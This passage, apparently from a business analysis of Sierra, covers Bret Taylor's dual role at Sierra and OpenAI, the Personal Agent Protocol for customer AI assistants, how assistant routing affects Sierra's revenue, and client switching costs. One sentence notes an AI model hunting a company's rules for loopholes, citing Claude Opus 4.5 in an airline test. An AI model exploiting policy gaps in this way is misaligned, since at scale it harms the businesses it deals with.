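The usual remedy is recusal, in which a director leaves the discussion and doesn't vote when the two companies' interests conflict. Recusal works well for a single contract between the companies but less well for confidential information, because someone who has seen OpenAI's plans for prices and new models can't forget them when deciding what Sierra should build. Other suppliers may also hesitate to tell Sierra about their plans. Recusal becomes impractical if customer service agents grow into a large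 part of OpenAI's business, because its chair would have to miss many of the most important discussions.

Stanciuc describes Taylor as OpenAI's chair, while Taylor's biography on Sierra's website mentions only a seat on OpenAI's board. Neither the biography nor the funding announcement explains how Taylor keeps the OpenAI role separate from the job at Sierra. An investor in Sierra should ask which OpenAI decisions Taylor stays out of, who checks this, and whether Sierra pays the same prices for models as its competitors do.

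Some signs suggest that Taylor can't simply steer OpenAI towards Sierra's projects. OpenAI had not joined when Taylor and Meta presented a new standard for AI assistants in October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. By mid-November, OpenAI's logo appeared among those of the project's partners. OpenAI's offer to charge by outcome is also hard to explain as a favour to Sierra.

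If Taylor left OpenAI's board to end the conflict, Sierra might lose some of the access and prestige that come with the role. The announced figures don't show how much these have helped Sierra win clients.

### When customers send an assistant

Sierra's conversations have so far been with people, but that is starting to change as companies release personal AI agents. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can work on a task for a long time without further instructions (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects such agents to replace web forms and mobile apps, according to the summary of an interview in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

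To return a jacket for a customer today, an AI assistant usually has to log in with the customer's password and click through the shop's website. It can then do anything the customer can, including placing new orders. The shop can block the assistant, but that also prevents it from making the return. On 6 October 2026, Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, to create options between full access and none. Sierra is also promoting a white paper on personal agents to large companies, with a link at the top of its funding announcement.

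Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* illustrates this with a jacket return at an invented shop. The customer's assistant first reads a small file on the shop's website, which lists what assistants may do there and how to reach the shop. It can ask about the return policy without the customer signing in. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and decides whether the assistant may only view the account or also change it. A hotel could let any assistant search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

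The company also chooses how the assistant does the work, and Sierra's income depends heavily on this choice. In the table below, an API is a connection that lets one program use another directly.

| Route | How the assistant returns the jacket | What Sierra earns under outcome pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Opens the returns page and fills in the form | Nothing |
| API | Sends the return straight to the order system | Nothing |
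| Company's agent | Explains the request in a conversation | A fee, if Sierra runs the agent and it completes the return |

Simple requests are the most likely to bypass Sierra. On most of its stores, Shopify already gives assistants direct commands for searching the store's policies and managing orders, though for now these commands work only in some browsers. An assistant that can use them doesn't need to discuss a return with another AI agent. If 30% of a shop's customers used assistants, and two-thirds of those assistants went through an API, Sierra would lose 20% of its income from that shop's returns, however well its agent worked.

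Other requests would still need a conversation. If the jacket is outside the return period but has a broken zip, somebody has to judge whether the shop should accept it. Assistants could make these conversations easier by sending order numbers as text, which avoids mistakes caused by noise or accents, and a customer who has signed in has already proved who they are. A text exchange would cost Sierra much less than a phone call, though clients would soon ask for a lower price.

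A Sierra agent that keeps subscribers by offering them a discount may do well with people who called on impulse. It would probably do worse with an AI assistant that has instructions to cancel and can compare every competing offer in seconds. Neely (2026) warns in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that brand and loyalty could lose their influence as a result, leaving a business as a "fulfilment endpoint" while the customer's assistant controls the relationship. If so, customers would reach businesses through Meta's or OpenAI's assistants, and Sierra would supply the agents that those assistants deal with. Neely is a consultant who advises companies on such changes, and no one has yet measured the effect.

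Capable assistants might also search a company's rules for gaps, much as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the airline test. A trick for changing a cheap ticket costs the airline little if one customer finds it, but an assistant that millions of people use could apply it for all of them.

### How far the protocol has got

Sierra published a draft of the Personal Agent Protocol on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. In that time the number of partners grew from just over 40 to more than 100, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (박, 2026), written for the Korean PyTorch community. Sierra said that every Shopify store now publishes the necessary file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits.

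Actual use seems to be at an earlier stage. When 박 checked three Shopify stores and the online bank Mercury on 17 November, their files still followed version 0.4, which an assistant built only for version 1.0 can't read. Mercury lets customers' assistants check balances and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets them look up flights and bookings, but is still working on purchases within the conversation. Sierra also named the lender Synchrony as a user, but Synchrony is only exploring the idea. Payments tied to a customer's signed approval are still only planned.

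Other groups also want to write these rules. Stripe and Shopify joined a protocol run by Visa before they became partners in Sierra's (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Visa's standard identifies which assistant is calling, while Sierra's covers whom the assistant represents and what it may do, so a shop might use both. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an independent guide from poppy.md, describes a more direct overlap between Sierra's protocol and one that Decagon announced the same day. Decagon's proposal has since become, at least nominally, a contribution to Sierra's project.

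Even if the protocol succeeds, it may not bring Sierra any revenue. It is free under an open licence, so Decagon's agents can use it as easily as Sierra's. Neely expects the money to go to whoever sets the default permissions and sees the traffic across many businesses. Meta is in a better position to do this than Sierra because it owns the assistant. The protocol is probably worth more to Sierra as insurance. If assistants are coming anyway, Sierra would rather have a standard that includes a company's own agent than one that leaves it out.

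### What would keep a client with Sierra

Competition matters less if clients find it hard to leave Sierra. A client's agent depends on procedures the client has written and tested, records of past conversations, and connections to the client's systems. Some clients also rely on Sierra employees who know how these parts work together. Contrary Research also points to audit records and control over policies, which it believes now determine which supplier a large company chooses.

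The connections are mostly a one-time expense. The client has already worked out which of its old systems holds the correct address and who may approve a refund, and it can reuse that knowledge with another supplier. Standards for connecting AI to company systems reduce the remaining work. The procedures are in plain language, and the client can export its customer memories. Customers need no retraining because they just talk to a different agent, whereas with older business software, thousands of employees had to learn new screens.

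A large client can also switch suppliers gradually, for example by sending 5% of its calls to Decagon, comparing the results and increasing the share each month. Large corporations often use several suppliers already, so they have a replacement running before they decide to leave Sierra.

Clients may find it hard to leave Sierra, less because of the work of moving files than because they would need to gain confidence in a new agent. A procedure that works with Sierra's combination of models may fail with another supplier's, so the client has to test everything again. At a bank, lawyers, security staff and perhaps regulators have to approve the new agent. The client may discover exceptions that nobody wrote down only when the new agent gets them wrong. Sequoia Capital says that a good deployment needs a deep partnership with the client, which is harder to transfer than a list of procedures.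 Sequoia is an investor in Sierra, so it has an interest in that being true.

Sierra also argues that its agents improve with every interaction, but the billing and purchase records they use stay in the client's own systems. A new agent with access to those records and the exported memories would start with most of the same information. Sierra would keep an advantage in knowing which responses had worked best, if that knowledge is stored in its own software.

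A rough calculation shows how much these switching costs could protect Sierra. Suppose a client pays Sierra $3 million a year for two million resolutions, and a competitor offers equally good service for $1 per resolution instead of $1.50, saving the client $1 million a year. If switching takes eight people six months, at $200,000 a year each, it costs $800,000, which the client recovers in under ten months. Spread over three years, that is only about 13 cents per resolution. Sierra couldn't charge much more than that above an equally good competitor's price without giving the client a reason to leave.

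A small difference in quality can determine whether switching saves money. If the competitor resolves 55% of conversations instead of 60%, the client's bill falls by about $1.17 million, but employees have to handle 167,000 more conversations. At $10 per conversation, the extra work costs $1.67 million, and the client loses $500,000 a year by switching. At $4, in a cheaper call centre, the client still saves $500,000. A client with expensive American staff therefore has good reason to stay with the better agent, even at a higher price.

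Ghostwriter, which lets clients build their own agents, could make it easier for them to leave Sierra. When Sierra's employees built every agent, they knew details of a client's procedures that the client's staff might not. Now that knowledge stays with the client, which saves Sierra work but also makes it easier to replace. A careful client can also secure the right to take its test conversations, their correct results and its approval records elsewhere. It could then use them to test a competitor's agent on its own requests before each renewal, and Sierra would have to match the result.
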